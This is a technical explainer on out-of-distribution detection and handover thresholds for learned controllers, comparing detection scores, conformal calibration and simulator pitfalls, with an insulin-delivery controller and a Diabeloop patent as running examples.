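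Mahalanobis distance takes little compute and needs little data when there are few variables, but it assumes that the data form one oval cloud. If the training data consisted of nights with little insulin and mealtimes with a lot, the mean would lie between the two groups, and a state at the mean would score zero even if no simulated patient had ever been in it.

Adding variables can also hide a clear warning. Going from 2 variables to 96 raises the 99% limit from 9.2 to about 131. Suppose the glucose and insulin values above are two of the 96, and the other 94 are ordinary and unrelated to them. Those 94 contribute about 94 on average, so the total is about 109, well under the limit. Real glucose readings are strongly related to each other, which changes the numbers, but dilution is still a reason to score a few important variables separately.

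### Compressing the state first

One way to handle many variables is to compress them with a neural network and measure distance in the compressed version. *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (Saxena and Scheinker, 2026) does this for a simulated particle accelerator, where a learned controller sets the strengths of 22 magnets. Each observation describes the shape of the beam with 16,000 numbers. An autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input into a few numbers and rebuild it from them, reduces these to three. The squared Mahalanobis distance of those three numbers determines when to switch between the learned controller and the fallback. The fallback is extremum seeking, a slower method that adjusts the magnets by trial and needs no model of the accelerator.

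To test the score, Saxena and Scheinker moved one magnet by up to a metre, which never happened in training. The detector receives only the beam shape, not the magnet's position. Most ordinary beams had distances of roughly 2 to 4, while the largest displacements produced distances of 5 or 6. Small displacements produced distances within the ordinary range. Saxena and Scheinker did not fix a threshold or report how the complete system performs when it switches, so the experiment is stronger evidence for the score than for the gate.

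The detector and the controller were also trained on different data. Saxena and Scheinker trained the autoencoder on 680,000 beams produced by random changes around one expert-tuned setting, whereas the controller was trained on varied incoming beams and several beamline configurations. The distance therefore measures how far a beam is from good operation near that setting, which may differ from how far it is from the controller's training data. A hospital team would have the same problem if it trained an autoencoder on stable patients and a controller on both stable and unstable ones.

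Compression also discards information, and differences in the discarded information cannot raise the distance. The reconstruction error, *u(x)* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖², is a partial check, and it also rose as the magnet moved. But a flexible autoencoder sometimes reconstructs unfamiliar inputs well. Orthonormal certificates, which are functions trained to return zero on familiar data, are another learned score of unfamiliarity.

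### Disagreement and prediction error

Several networks trained on different samples of the same data tend to agree where data are plentiful and to differ where they are scarce. If *M* networks each predict the next state, with predictions *ŝₘ* and average *s̄*, the ensemble's disagreement is

*u* = (1/*M*) Σ ‖*ŝₘ* − *s̄*‖²

The gate can calculate the disagreement between the networks' forecasts before the pump delivers the dose, because the calculation does not need the outcome. For the same reason, it cannot detect that the patient has stopped responding as predicted. If every network was trained on a simulator without infections, they can all make the same wrong forecast.

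A dynamics-model score does compare the forecast with the outcome. Haider and colleagues train five networks to predict the next state as a distribution, then draw 200 possible outcomes from each. In their method, called PEDM, the score combines the errors of these 1,000 guesses. A common version keeps only the smallest:

*u* = the smallest ‖*s*ₜ₊₁ − *ŝ*‖² among all the guesses

Keeping only the smallest error among the model's predictions makes the score tolerant of normal randomness. If unannounced meals were common in training, some of the predictions include a meal, and a glucose rise after lunch lies close to one of them. But when the model's uncertainty is very high, its predictions spread so widely that almost any outcome lies near one. An unfamiliar state can therefore lower the score.

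Prediction error is also available only one step later, after the patient has received the dose, and a single step shows very little of insulin's effect. Prashant and colleagues report that comparing states two steps apart instead of one made their transition detector more accurate but slower. They suggest longer gaps for systems whose changes are too small to notice from one step to the next.

### What a detection guarantee covers

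Prashant and colleagues add a statistical guarantee to a transition score. While the finished controller runs in the training environment, they train five autoencoders to reconstruct the next state, given the current one. They then record and rank the reconstruction errors for a fresh set of transitions from that environment. In use, the detector raises an alarm if all five networks' errors exceed a limit taken from the ranking.

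This technique is called conformal prediction. If a new transition comes from the same source as the calibration set, its error is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. A limit at the 95th percentile therefore flags about 5% of ordinary transitions, however the data are distributed. The calibration set has to be large and representative of the data the detector will process.

That guarantee concerns false alarms. Prashant and colleagues claim a stronger one, a true-positive rate of 1 − *δ*, meaning that the detector catches at least that share of OOD transitions. But they calibrate only on transitions from the training environment, which don't show how large the reconstruction errors will be after an infection or a pump fault. The detector would miss a disturbance that the autoencoders happen to reconstruct well.

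The published algorithm can also reach a high detection rate by flagging most transitions, including ordinary ones. It places the limit at the *δ* point of the ranking, so with *δ* = 0.05 about 95% of ordinary errors lie above it. With five networks, at most 5 × 5% = 25% of ordinary transitions can have an error below the limit on any network, and the detector flags the other 75% or more. It would also catch most disturbances, provided they are no easier to rebuild than ordinary transitions, but the learned controller would rarely be in charge. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false-alarm rate, and they use several networks to reduce false alarms.

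A developer who calibrates a clinical controller's alarm on simulated patients learns how often it will sound for simulated patients. Real patients are a different source of data, so even the guarantee about false alarms fails as soon as the controller is used on them.

Apart from the guarantee, Prashant and colleagues' detector did well in four simulated control tasks. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen disturbed case scores higher than a randomly chosen undisturbed one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their detector scored between 0.76 and 0.88 overall, and PEDM between 0.65 and 0.80. But Prashant and colleagues count highly unpredictable states as OOD by definition. In insulin dosing, that would again make the gate take over before every meal.

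### Adding up evidence over time

Small errors that always point the same way are more informative than one large error. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a classic way to collect them. With *e*ₜ the latest error, *ν* its normal average and *k* an allowance for noise,

*g*ₜ = max(0, *g*ₜ₋₁ + *e*ₜ − *ν* − *k*)

Suppose the normal average error is 0, the allowance is 0.5, and the alarm sounds when the sum passes 5 (made-up numbers again). An infection makes glucose fall 1 mg/dL less than predicted between readings. Each reading adds 0.5 to the sum, so the alarm sounds at the eleventh reading, after 55 minutes. A biscuit that causes a single error of 4 raises the sum to 3.5, which falls back to 0 over the next seven readings. If the detector scored each error separately, the biscuit would score four times as high as the infection.

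Other methods describe a window of recent readings by summary statistics. An earlier detector called DEXTER calculates 794 of them for each variable. Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, cut this to two for a window of ten readings. One is the mean. The other measures how close the last reading *x*₁₀ is to the nine before it:

similarity = *c* · exp(−Σ(*x*₁₀ − *x*ⱼ)² / *σ*²)

where *c* and *σ* are constants that set the sensitivity. For each variable, a method called an isolation forest scores how unusual the two statistics are, and the detector averages the results. Training took about 2 seconds, against 20 minutes for DEXTER. With time-correlated noise added to the sensor readings of two simulated systems, DEEDEE matched or beat DEXTER in 7 of 12 tests, and in 10 of 12 when the noise disturbed the system itself.

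A designer can add a window score with almost no extra computation, but these two statistics ignore the order of readings and the relationships between variables, both of which matter for glucose. Ten readings that fall steadily from 145 to 100 mg/dL have the same mean and similarity as ten that rise steadily from 100 to 145, so DEEDEE cannot tell them apart. It also treats each variable separately, so it would miss the unusual combination of low glucose and high active insulin that Mahalanobis distance caught.

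Its results on changed dynamics are also mixed. On a simulated robot arm with severe disturbances, PEDM scored 0.95 or more on four of five types, while DEEDEE stayed between 0.65 and 0.72. On a second robot task, DEEDEE usually did better than PEDM.

### Comparing the scores on the same disturbances

Each of these results comes from a test that the method's developers chose. In *OOD-RL-Bench* (July 2026), Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew tested eight scores on the same nine disturbances in LunarLander, a simple simulation in which a learned controller lands a spacecraft by firing its engines. They fitted every score to 30 undisturbed flights, then ran 20 flights of up to 500 steps for each disturbance, starting the disturbance a third of the way through.

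The table gives the best of the eight scores for each disturbance. The delay is the average number of steps from the start of the disturbance to that score's first alarm, and a delay of 334 means the alarm never sounded.

| Disturbance | Best score | AUROC | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sensor noise | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Readings drop to zero at random | Window statistics | 0.998 | 0.9 |
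| Readings shuffled in time | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0.0 |
| All readings shift abruptly | Kernel density | 0.997 | 0.0 |
| Engine command gets stuck | Kernel density | 0.919 | 45.3 |
| Every movement is exaggerated | PEDM | 0.927 | 297.3 |
| Exaggeration grows gradually | PEDM | 0.869 | 326.1 |
| Readings arrive late | PEDM | 0.697 | 322.8 |
| One engine's effect changes | PEDM | 0.636 | 334.0 |

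Faulty readings were easy to detect, but changed dynamics were harder. PEDM had the best average AUROC at 0.874, followed by window statistics at 0.839. Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.649, and CUSUM averaged 0.495, which is no better than guessing.

The stuck engine resembles a blocked infusion tube because the log records the command but not whether it was carried out. Kernel density detected the stuck engine without any information about the engine, because the spacecraft drifted into unusual states. A blocked tube would likewise be detected only once glucose had drifted to unusual levels.

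PEDM's long delays come mostly from its threshold, which Mittag and colleagues set at the highest score seen in undisturbed validation data. Its scores could therefore separate disturbed from undisturbed steps well and still almost never trigger an alarm. Window statistics detected exaggerated movement after 27 steps, with an AUROC of 0.899. A designer choosing by AUROC alone would have picked PEDM, which took ten times as long.

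PEDM detected large disturbances much better than small ones, scoring 0.927 when every movement was 120% larger than normal and 0.608 when every movement was 15% larger. If the same held for patients, a modest loss of insulin sensitivity would be very hard to detect from one step to the next.

Mittag and colleagues also found a flaw in the usual way of testing. Many studies compare scores after a disturbance begins with scores from earlier in the same run, although some scores rise during a run even when nothing is wrong. One of the eight, which measures how fast nearby trajectories separate, had an AUROC of 0.901 by the usual method. The AUROC fell to 0.539 when each disturbed step was matched with the same step of an undisturbed run. The same error can occur in clinical tests. A score that is always higher in the afternoon would seem to detect any illness that starts at noon. DEEDEE's results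 also come from comparisons within a run, so time effects may have influenced them.

### The irreversibility study

Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) published a larger study in November, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*. They tested 15 detectors in six simulated environments, from LunarLander to a walking humanoid, with ten separately trained controllers in each. They chose the strength of every disturbance before looking at any detector's results, and matched all comparisons by time step.

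Their own detector, ACTI, borrows an idea from physics. One network predicts the next state from the current state and action, and a second works backwards from the next state to the current one. Writing *q*ᶠ and *q*ʳ for the probabilities that the two networks assign to what happened, the raw score is

*i*ₜ = log *q*ᶠ(*s*ₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) − log *q*ʳ(*s*ₜ | *s*ₜ₊₁, *a*ₜ)

ACTI measures how far this value lies from its normal level at that time step and averages the result over the last 20 steps.

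It had the highest average AUROC, 0.958 against 0.917 for PEDM, and its lead was widest for the weakest disturbances, at 0.923 against 0.827. It also took 1.7 microseconds per transition, compared with 222 for PEDM. Both are fast enough for a pump that acts every five minutes, but the smaller calculation would suit a small battery-powered device.

The backward network was unnecessary. A version with only the forward network had a statistically indistinguishable AUROC and raised the alarm about two steps sooner, and Mittag and colleagues recommend it over their original design. Most of the benefit came from simpler parts of the method. At medium disturbance strength, averaging over 20 steps raised the AUROC by 0.040 but delayed the alarm by four steps. Comparing each score with the normal level for its time step added 0.009. In anaesthesia, time steps can naturally be counted from the start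 of the infusion. Insulin delivery has no equivalent starting point, though the time of day might serve.

Including the action in the model added only 0.010, whereas the estimated gain was 0.09 in an early trial with one controller and no time matching. The controllers were nearly deterministic, so the action added little information beyond the state. The same may hold for a learned insulin controller, as long as the pump delivers the dose the controller sets.

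The average of 0.958 makes all the methods look somewhat better than they are, because it covers only the four disturbances that Mittag and colleagues could control properly in every environment. Three of these alter the recorded readings, and the fourth is the stuck command. Late readings and a change in one action's effect, the two hardest cases in July, qualified in only two environments each. For late readings, the best detector scored 0.733 in LunarLander and 0.720 in the video game Breakout. For a changed action effect, ACTI scored 0.894 in Breakout, but no detector scored above 0.65 in Acrobot, a simulated two-part pendulum.

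The hard cases in these environments have close clinical counterparts. The lag of a glucose sensor can change, and an infection that halves the effect of insulin changes the effect of one action. However, none of the environments contains a patient, and a lander responds to its engine far sooner than glucose responds to insulin. The results support a gate with at least two scores. One would use recent readings to detect sensor faults and take little compute. The other would be a dose-dependent prediction error, averaged over time, to detect changes in the patient's response. The results give little reason to expect that even the second score would detect the infection quickly.

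## Setting the threshold, with an insulin controller as the example

To use an OOD score as a gate, someone must choose the value above which the fallback takes over. This threshold is usually set by holding out some familiar data, scoring it, and taking a high percentile of those scores. Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz (2018) suggest this method in *Single-Model Uncertainties for Deep Learning* for orthonormal certificates, the score used in the insulin controller described below. Its main advantage is that it needs no examples of unfamiliar states, since nobody can list in advance everything that might happen to a patient.

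### What the 99th percentile costs

With the threshold at the 99th percentile, the gate flags 1% of familiar readings by design. A glucose sensor that reports every 5 minutes gives 288 readings a day, so a patient would average about 2.9 flags a day even when nothing unusual is happening.

Whether that is acceptable depends on how often a handover is needed. Suppose that 0.5% of readings need one and that the gate catches 65% of those (both numbers are made up). Out of 100,000 readings, which take nearly a year to collect:

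- 500 need a handover, and the gate flags 325 of them
- 99,500 do not, and the gate flags 995 of them

Only 325 of the 1,320 flags are correct, about one in four. If the need were ten times rarer, about one flag in 32 would be correct, even with the same sensitivity and false-positive rate.

Raising the threshold to the 99.9th percentile would cut the false flags to about 100, but the gate would also miss more. If its sensitivity dropped to 40%, it would miss 300 of the 500 readings instead of 175, though two in three flags would be correct. The better threshold depends partly on what a false flag does. An unnecessary five-minute pause in insulin does little harm, but people tend to switch off an alarm that keeps waking them at night for no reason.

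The percentile determines the false-positive rate but not the 65%. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) measured both sides of the trade-off for a simulated car, where they could calculate exactly which states were unsafe. With a threshold calibrated on familiar data, their safety monitor correctly classified 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced the figure for unsafe states to 43%. Lowering it by 0.3 had a smaller effect, reducing the figure for safe states to 85%. A clinical score may not behave the same way, but a designer who has only familiar data cannot tell how close the threshold is to such a drop.

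### Why flags come in clusters

The rate of 2.9 flags a day is an average, and few days would be close to it because flags can cluster. In the four-hour state of Fox and colleagues' controller, 47 of the 48 glucose readings also appear in the previous state. One odd reading therefore stays in the state for four hours and could set off 48 flags in a row. A patient with one such episode every 17 days has the same average as a patient with three separate flags on most days, but would experience the device very differently.

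If flags were independent, 94% of ordinary days would contain at least one. Reducing that to 5% would require a false-positive rate of about 1 in 5,600 readings. Clustering makes the target easier to reach because the same number of flags falls on fewer days, but a per-reading percentile does not show how much easier.

Correlation also makes calibration data less informative than they look. Ten thousand readings cover only 35 days and may come from one person. Robotics researchers deal with this by treating a whole run as one data point. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) describes a robot monitor that reduces each run to a single number and takes a percentile of those numbers.

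Seo and colleagues use a two-step version that allows for a few stray flags. For an insulin controller with 99 familiar days, the first step would be to find, for each day, the score that only 1% of that day's readings exceed. The second would be to use the 95th smallest of these 99 scores as the threshold. If new days come from the same source, at least 95% of them will have no more than two flags, however strongly the readings within a day depend on each other.

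Scores for familiar inputs may also change with the time of day. Suppose they run high in the six hours after meals, which contain 72 readings. All 2.9 daily flags could then fall in those hours, leaving the threshold too loose to catch much at night, when the patient is asleep. Separate thresholds for night and for the hours after meals would correct this, but each would be based on less data. *ReAP* (2026), a failure monitor for robots, also varies its threshold, because scores differ between the stages of a successful task.

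### The Diabeloop design

Diabeloop, a French company that makes software for automated insulin delivery, has published a design that combines a learned insulin controller with an OOD gate. Louis, Romero Ugalde and colleagues presented the controller in a 2022 workshop abstract, *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automatic Insulin Delivery in Type I Diabetes*. They trained the policy network with evolution strategies. This method tests many copies of a network, each with small random changes to its weights, and moves the weights towards the copies that earned more reward, without calculating how each weight affected the result.

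Louis and colleagues report that the policy matched the best published results and learned the basics of insulin therapy without any built-in medical knowledge. They then added a measure of uncertainty that needs no further training of the policy. They describe this addition as "paving the way for real life clinical trials".

The abstract does not explain the measure, but Louis is also the sole inventor on a Diabeloop patent that describes one. This is US patent 12036391, *Method for determining an uncertainty level of deep reinforcement learning network*, granted in July 2024. The gate in the patent works in four steps:

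1. The software assembles the state from glucose readings, past insulin doses and an estimate of the carbohydrate that has not yet reached the blood. It can add announced meals.
2. The policy network processes the state, and the software copies the output of its second-to-last layer. This is a list of numbers, or features, from which the last layer calculates the dose.
3. A set of small functions, the certificates, turns the features into a score.
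4. If the score is below the threshold, the pump uses the network's dose. Otherwise another algorithm, such as a PID controller, calculates the dose from the patient's state.

Taking features from inside the policy network saves computation, because the network calculates them anyway. It also limits the gate to detecting differences that those features represent. If the features don't depend on the time of day, two states that differ only in the time get the same score and the same dose.

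### How the certificates learn

In the simplest version, each certificate is a list of weights. It multiplies every feature by a weight and adds up the results, plus a constant. Write *φ(x)* for the features of state *x*, and *C* for the matrix whose columns are the certificates. Following Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz, the score is the sum of the squared outputs:

*u(x)* = ‖*C*ᵀ*φ(x)*‖²

Training chooses the *C* that minimises

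*L(C)* = (1/*n*) Σ ‖*C*ᵀ*φ(xᵢ)*‖² + *λ*‖*C*ᵀ*C* − *I*‖

The first term is the average score of the *n* training states, so minimising it pushes the scores of familiar states towards zero. Setting every weight to zero would minimise this term, but it would be useless because every state, however strange, would then score zero.

The second term rules that out. *C*ᵀ*C* contains the dot product of every pair of certificates, and *I* is the identity matrix, with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The penalty is zero when every certificate has length one and is perpendicular to the others, so none repeats another. *λ* sets the penalty's weight relative to the first term.

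Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz tested certificates on four image datasets. They trained classifiers on half the classes in each dataset and used the score to detect images from the other half. The AUROC ranged from 0.83 to 0.95 with the penalty and from 0.78 to 0.91 without it. Using distance to the nearest training images instead gave an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.74.

For insulin, Diabeloop reports in the patent only that the uncertainty rises with noise in the glucose readings, meal announcements or insulin doses, and gives no figures. Noise was also the easiest disturbance to detect in Mittag and colleagues' tests on simulated spacecraft, so this result is little evidence that the uncertainty would also rise with an infection or a blocked tube.

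### A certificate in two dimensions

Suppose the network has two features that are always equal in training, as in (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). The training features lie on a line in the direction (1, 1). The certificate (1, −1)/√2 has length one and is perpendicular to that line. For a familiar state with features (2, 2), the certificate's output is (2 − 2)/√2 = 0. For a new state with features (2, 0), the output is (2 − 0)/√2 = √2, so the squared score is 2.

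Real features would scatter a little around the line. If the scatter across it is normally distributed with a variance of 0.01, then 99% of familiar scores are below 0.066. A threshold at the 99th percentile would be 0.066, and the score of 2 would be far above it.

A state with features (50, 50) scores zero even though it is far from all the training data, because the certificate measures distance across the line but not along it. Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz show that linear certificates trained this way converge on the directions in which the training features vary least, so they have difficulty detecting a departure in any other direction. Mahalanobis distance would easily flag (50, 50).

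A second certificate, (1, 1)/√2, would catch it too, but would also raise the scores of ordinary states. Without the added constants, the total would be 8 for the familiar (2, 2) and 4 for the unfamiliar (2, 0). Omitting the second certificate keeps familiar scores low, but changes along (1, 1) then have no effect on the score.

This design differs from the scores in the previous section because Diabeloop fits the certificates to states selected because the policy gave good doses in them. It leaves out states that were common in training but that the policy handled badly, so these states may get high scores. Plain distance would miss them. The patent recommends fitting to simulated states, because developers can run the policy from each one and check how the patient does.

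Leaving a state out of the training data does not guarantee it a high score, though. If the developers train the certificate on (1, 1) and (3, 3) but exclude (2, 2) because the policy overdosed there, (2, 2) still scores zero.

### Tuning the threshold by simulated outcomes

Diabeloop sets the threshold based on outcomes in simulated patients rather than a percentile. One rule in the patent excludes all states that lead to glucose below 54 or above 250 mg/dL within the next hour. Another sets limits on safety indicators, such as a minimum time in range and a maximum time with low glucose, based on how well the fallback algorithm performs. The developers run simulations with different thresholds and keep the highest one that meets the limits.

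They want the highest because it leaves the learned controller in charge for longest. In the following made-up results, the limits are at least 72% time in range and at most 2% of time below 70 mg/dL:

| Threshold | Learned controller in charge | Time in range | Time below 70 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 73% | 1.1% |
| 1.0 | 85% | 76% | 1.4% |
| 2.0 | 96% | 78% | 1.9% |
| 4.0 | 99% | 78% | 2.6% |

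The developers would choose 2.0. A percentile rule would not have used the last two columns, which matter because a score can track a model's errors without tracking danger to the patient. Tan (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Blood Glucose Prediction from Continuous Glucose Monitoring Data*, used records from people with type 1 diabetes and found that the uncertainty of glucose forecasts tracked their error well but clinical risk only weakly.

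The rule about 54 and 250 mg/dL is hard to apply because excluding every harmful state requires a threshold below the lowest score among them. If even one harmful state scored 0.02 in the two-dimensional example, a threshold just under that would also flag about 16% of familiar states, or 45 readings a day. A large unannounced meal could produce a harmful state with such a low score, because the state just before the meal looks ordinary.

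The one-hour limit is also short for a drug as slow as insulin. A dose at 15:00 that pushes glucose below 54 at 16:45 passes the test. The states after 15:45 would fail it, but by then the pump has delivered the insulin.

These rules appear in the patent's description, whereas its claims mention only tuning the threshold "according to simulation results". The patent contains no results from patients, and patent offices assess novelty rather than safety. It is not established whether any Diabeloop product uses the design. According to Diabeloop's *Automated insulin delivery app* page, 20 adults switched to the company's current app, DBLG2, from the previous version in a non-randomised study, and their time in range was no worse. The study does not show that the app contains a learned policy or this gate.

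### A threshold inherits the simulator's errors

In the patent's recommended version, the simulator supplies both the states for the certificates and the results used to set the threshold. If the policy was also trained in the simulator, then the policy, certificates and threshold all depend on the same virtual patients. If those patients never exercise, the tuning runs can't show whether a threshold would let a cyclist come to harm. A threshold of 2.0 would pass the tuning runs even if real cyclists needed 1.0. The gate is supposed to protect patients from the simulator's mistakes, so tuning it in the same simulator is circular.

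Kwon and colleagues did not tune a gate, but their finding that policies broke safety limits on new virtual patients gives some idea of the risk. The most direct measurements of the problem come from outside medicine. In *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*, Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026) studied a network that estimates a spacecraft's position and orientation from a photograph. A threshold calibrated on computer-generated images sets the range of answers that should include the true one. This threshold was too small for real images. For up to 43.5% of them, the network returned a plausible range that left out the true answer, with no sign of an error.

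*Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (2026) reports a similar result on the same spacecraft benchmark. Ranges calibrated to contain the truth 90% of the time on synthetic images would have to be 1.2 to 13 times as wide to do so on real images. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Diagnosing and narrowing the simulation-to-real gap in powder X-ray diffraction* that error margins calibrated on simulated data were also too narrow for real measurements of crystals.

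An OOD gate's threshold, if set in simulation, can be too low or too high for real patients. Real glucose traces reflect noise and habits that the simulator lacks, so their scores will probably be higher. A percentile threshold from the simulator would then flag far more than 1% of readings. This error would be easy to notice, and the patient would spend more time on the fallback. A threshold tuned to simulated outcomes can instead be too high, in which case the gate fails to trigger while patients come to harm. A team that raises the threshold to stop the false alarms may turn the first error into the second.

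Before involving real patients, developers can weaken the objection by tuning the threshold on virtual patients left out of the policy's training, or in a different simulator that includes exercise and illness. This tests the gate only against the differences the developers thought of.

### Recalibrating on real data

One remedy is to set the threshold with data from real patients. Wang and colleagues did the equivalent for crystals, and recalibrating on real measurements brought the error margins close to their intended reliability. But they knew the right answers for those measurements. A gate's developers usually have glucose traces without knowing how the learned controller would have dosed those patients, let alone how the patients would have responded.

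Recalibrating without that information can make the gate worse. The cyclist from the first section scored 4.6 against a threshold of 3.0. If 20% of readings from real patients exceed 3.0 and the 99th percentile of their scores is 6.5, moving the threshold to 6.5 restores the false-alarm rate to 1% but also lets the cyclist through. The learned controller still has no training for such states. The new threshold only changes the meaning of "familiar" from "like the training data" to "ordinary for real patients". It is safe only if the controller doses well in ordinary real states, which the gate was meant to check.

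Chenni and colleagues recalibrated without knowing the answers for real images. They used a second network to give synthetic images realistic light and texture while keeping the spacecraft in the same position, so the known answers still applied. Calibrating on these images cut the silent failures to at most 3.3%. The clinical equivalent would be to add real sensor noise, delays and gaps to simulated glucose traces while keeping the true glucose known. That could correct for differences in how glucose is measured, but not for an infection, which changes the response to the dose.

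### What conformal methods require

Conformal prediction, which Prashant and colleagues used for their transition detector, adjusts the percentile for the number of calibration scores. With *n* calibration scores and a tolerated false-alarm rate *α*, the threshold is the score in position

⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉

counting from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. The extra 1 counts the new score itself. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), another robot monitor, uses the plain percentile without this correction, so its false-alarm rate is only approximate. The correction matters most when there are few scores. A 5% rate needs at least 19 of them and a 1% rate at least 99, because below that the formula asks for a position that does not exist.

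The guarantee requires the calibration scores and the new score to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint probability. Readings five minutes apart don't meet this condition. Days from one patient may come closer, but a guarantee about new patients requires treating each patient as a single unit. A thousand days from ten patients then provide only ten exchangeable scores, too few for a 5% threshold.

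Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets a developer might have collected. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, tested how individual sets perform. They classified images of colon tissue and aimed for 90% coverage, meaning that the predicted set of tissue types should include the right one 90% of the time. When each calibration set had ten images, 19% of the sets gave less than 85% coverage.

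The shortfall occurs because, with ten scores and a 90% target, the threshold is the largest of the ten, and all ten fall below the true 85th percentile with probability 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. The shortfall disappeared with 200 images. For a gate calibrated on 99 patients at a 5% rate, the true false-alarm rate would usually be between 2% and 10%. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) offers a stricter version that holds with high probability for the particular calibration set a developer has.

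None of this makes simulated patients exchangeable with real ones. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a robust version of conformal prediction for cases where the two distributions differ by no more than a known amount. Suppose that amount is the largest possible difference in the probability of any event. If it is at most 3 percentage points, calibrating for 2% false alarms in simulation keeps the rate on real patients below 5%. If it could be 5 points or more, no finite threshold can guarantee that rate. The adjustment also raises the threshold, so the gate catches fewer out-of-distribution inputs, and determining how large the difference could be takes real patient data.

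A threshold can also adapt to the individual patient during use. *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (Liu, Zhang and Zhou, 2025) describes a controller for the UVA/Padova simulator. Before each dose, the controller forecasts glucose over the next 30 minutes, using percentiles of its recent forecast errors as a safety margin. After subtracting this margin, the forecast average must stay above 120 mg/dL, and glucose must not fall faster than 0.3 mg/dL a minute. If the dose fails either condition, the controller looks for the largest dose that meets both.

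The allowed risk is 1.8% for the average and 0.2% for the rate of fall. The system relies on the percentiles after 80 errors, although the conformal formula needs at least 499 errors for the 0.2% level. Over 14 days, three virtual adults spent 87.9% of the time in range and 6.1% below 70 mg/dL, compared with 16% below 70 mg/dL with a PID controller. The 2% total limits forecast errors, so it does not guarantee less than 2% of time with low glucose.

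Adapting to recent errors makes this kind of dose check more cautious when a patient becomes unpredictable, because larger errors widen the margin. An OOD gate whose threshold was a percentile of the patient's recent scores would instead become more permissive as an infection slowly developed, because the rising scores would also raise the threshold.

### Stopping rules that use the new setting

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) offers a way around the circularity, at least in theory. Its learner imitates an expert and may stop when it can no longer do so reliably. The learner receives the expert's states and actions in the training setting, but only the states the same expert passed through in the new setting. How states respond to actions can differ by any amount between the two settings.

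They ask for two properties. *Completeness* means the policy rarely stops in the training setting. *Soundness* means that, until it stops, the policy does almost as well in the new setting as the expert would have.

The method starts from all the candidate policies that match the expert on the training data. It picks one to run and a few others as validators, and the running policy stops as soon as any validator would act differently. For example, an expert might dose insulin for simulated patients that never exercise. Several policies reproduce those doses exactly, but when glucose falls steeply with little active insulin, one gives 0.1 units and another gives none. The training data don't show which dose the expert would give, so the running policy stops.

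Ordinary ensembles also use disagreement, but here the validators are chosen using states from the new setting. They are meant to ensure that, whichever candidate is really the expert, at least one validator disagrees with the running policy before that policy departs from the expert. Few validators are enough, by symmetry. If we draw 19 validators and one challenger at random from the same pool, the challenger is equally likely to be any of the 20, so the chance that it disagrees before all the validators is at most 1 in 20, however long the treatment lasts.

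With 232,000 trajectories from each setting, a million candidate policies and 95% confidence, the formulas of Goel and colleagues give a stopping rate of at most 3.4%. The extra cost before stopping is then at most about 14% of the largest possible cost of a trajectory. Both figures are worst-case bounds. If each trajectory is one day, each setting needs about 635 patient-years of data, which a company with 1,000 pump users could collect in eight months. But the theory needs independent trajectories, and days from the same user are not independent. The bounds also apply only to experts who always act the same way in the same state. For experts whose choices vary, as clinicians' do, halving the tolerated error can take eight times as much labelled data instead of four.

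Applying this theory to an insulin controller raises two further difficulties. The theory covers imitation, comparing the policy with the expert, so it provides no guarantee for a learned controller meant to dose better than any expert. Its limit on how often the policy stops also applies only in the training setting. Unless that setting is known to be similar to use with real patients, the policy could stop on the first day for every patient and still be sound.

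Goel and colleagues also bound the total cost when the policy stops and the expert takes over for the rest of the episode, even if the policy has already put the patient in danger. The bound holds only if the policy learned from the same expert who takes over, but overnight an insulin pump usually has only its fallback algorithm.

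## Choosing the fallback and managing the handover

When the gate triggers, something other than the learned controller has to set the treatment, often within minutes and in a situation nobody planned for. The fallback could be no new action, a fixed infusion, a simple automatic controller, a written protocol or a clinician. Which option is cautious depends on the treatment and on why the gate triggered.

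### What can take over

"No new action" is ambiguous. For a drug given in separate doses, it means skipping the next dose. For an infusion, it can mean stopping the pump or leaving it at its current rate, which was set by the controller whose output the gate has just rejected.

A fixed infusion runs at a preset rate. Insulin pumps already have one, the basal rate, which supplies the insulin a person needs between meals. According to *Toward a Personalized Basal Tuner for Detecting Basal Rate Inaccuracies*, all existing closed-loop systems return to the user's basal rate when they fail, and a badly set rate can then keep glucose too high or too low. Even a carefully set rate can be wrong on a given day, because unexpected changes in insulin needs are as common as expected ones.

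A PID controller, which is the fallback in Diabeloop's patent, can respond to such changes. So can a model-predictive controller, which chooses doses by forecasting glucose. But both rely on the same sensor readings as the learned controller. If the gate triggers because a faulty sensor reads 60 mg/dL when the true value is 140, the fallback will also act on 60. A model-predictive controller also needs a model of the patient. If the developers take that model from the simulator used to train the learned controller, the fallback will tend to fail on the same patients as the learned controller.

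A simple controller can also be unsafe. In the simulations by Liu, Zhang and Zhou, the PID controller left virtual adults with low glucose for far longer than the learned controller did. A gate that handed over to that PID controller could make patients worse off.

A written protocol, such as a table of insulin doses for each glucose level, works without the sensor if a nurse measures glucose another way, but it covers only the situations its writers anticipated. A clinician can check the tube, ask about exercise or give sugar, which no algorithm on a pump can do, but has to be awake and nearby.

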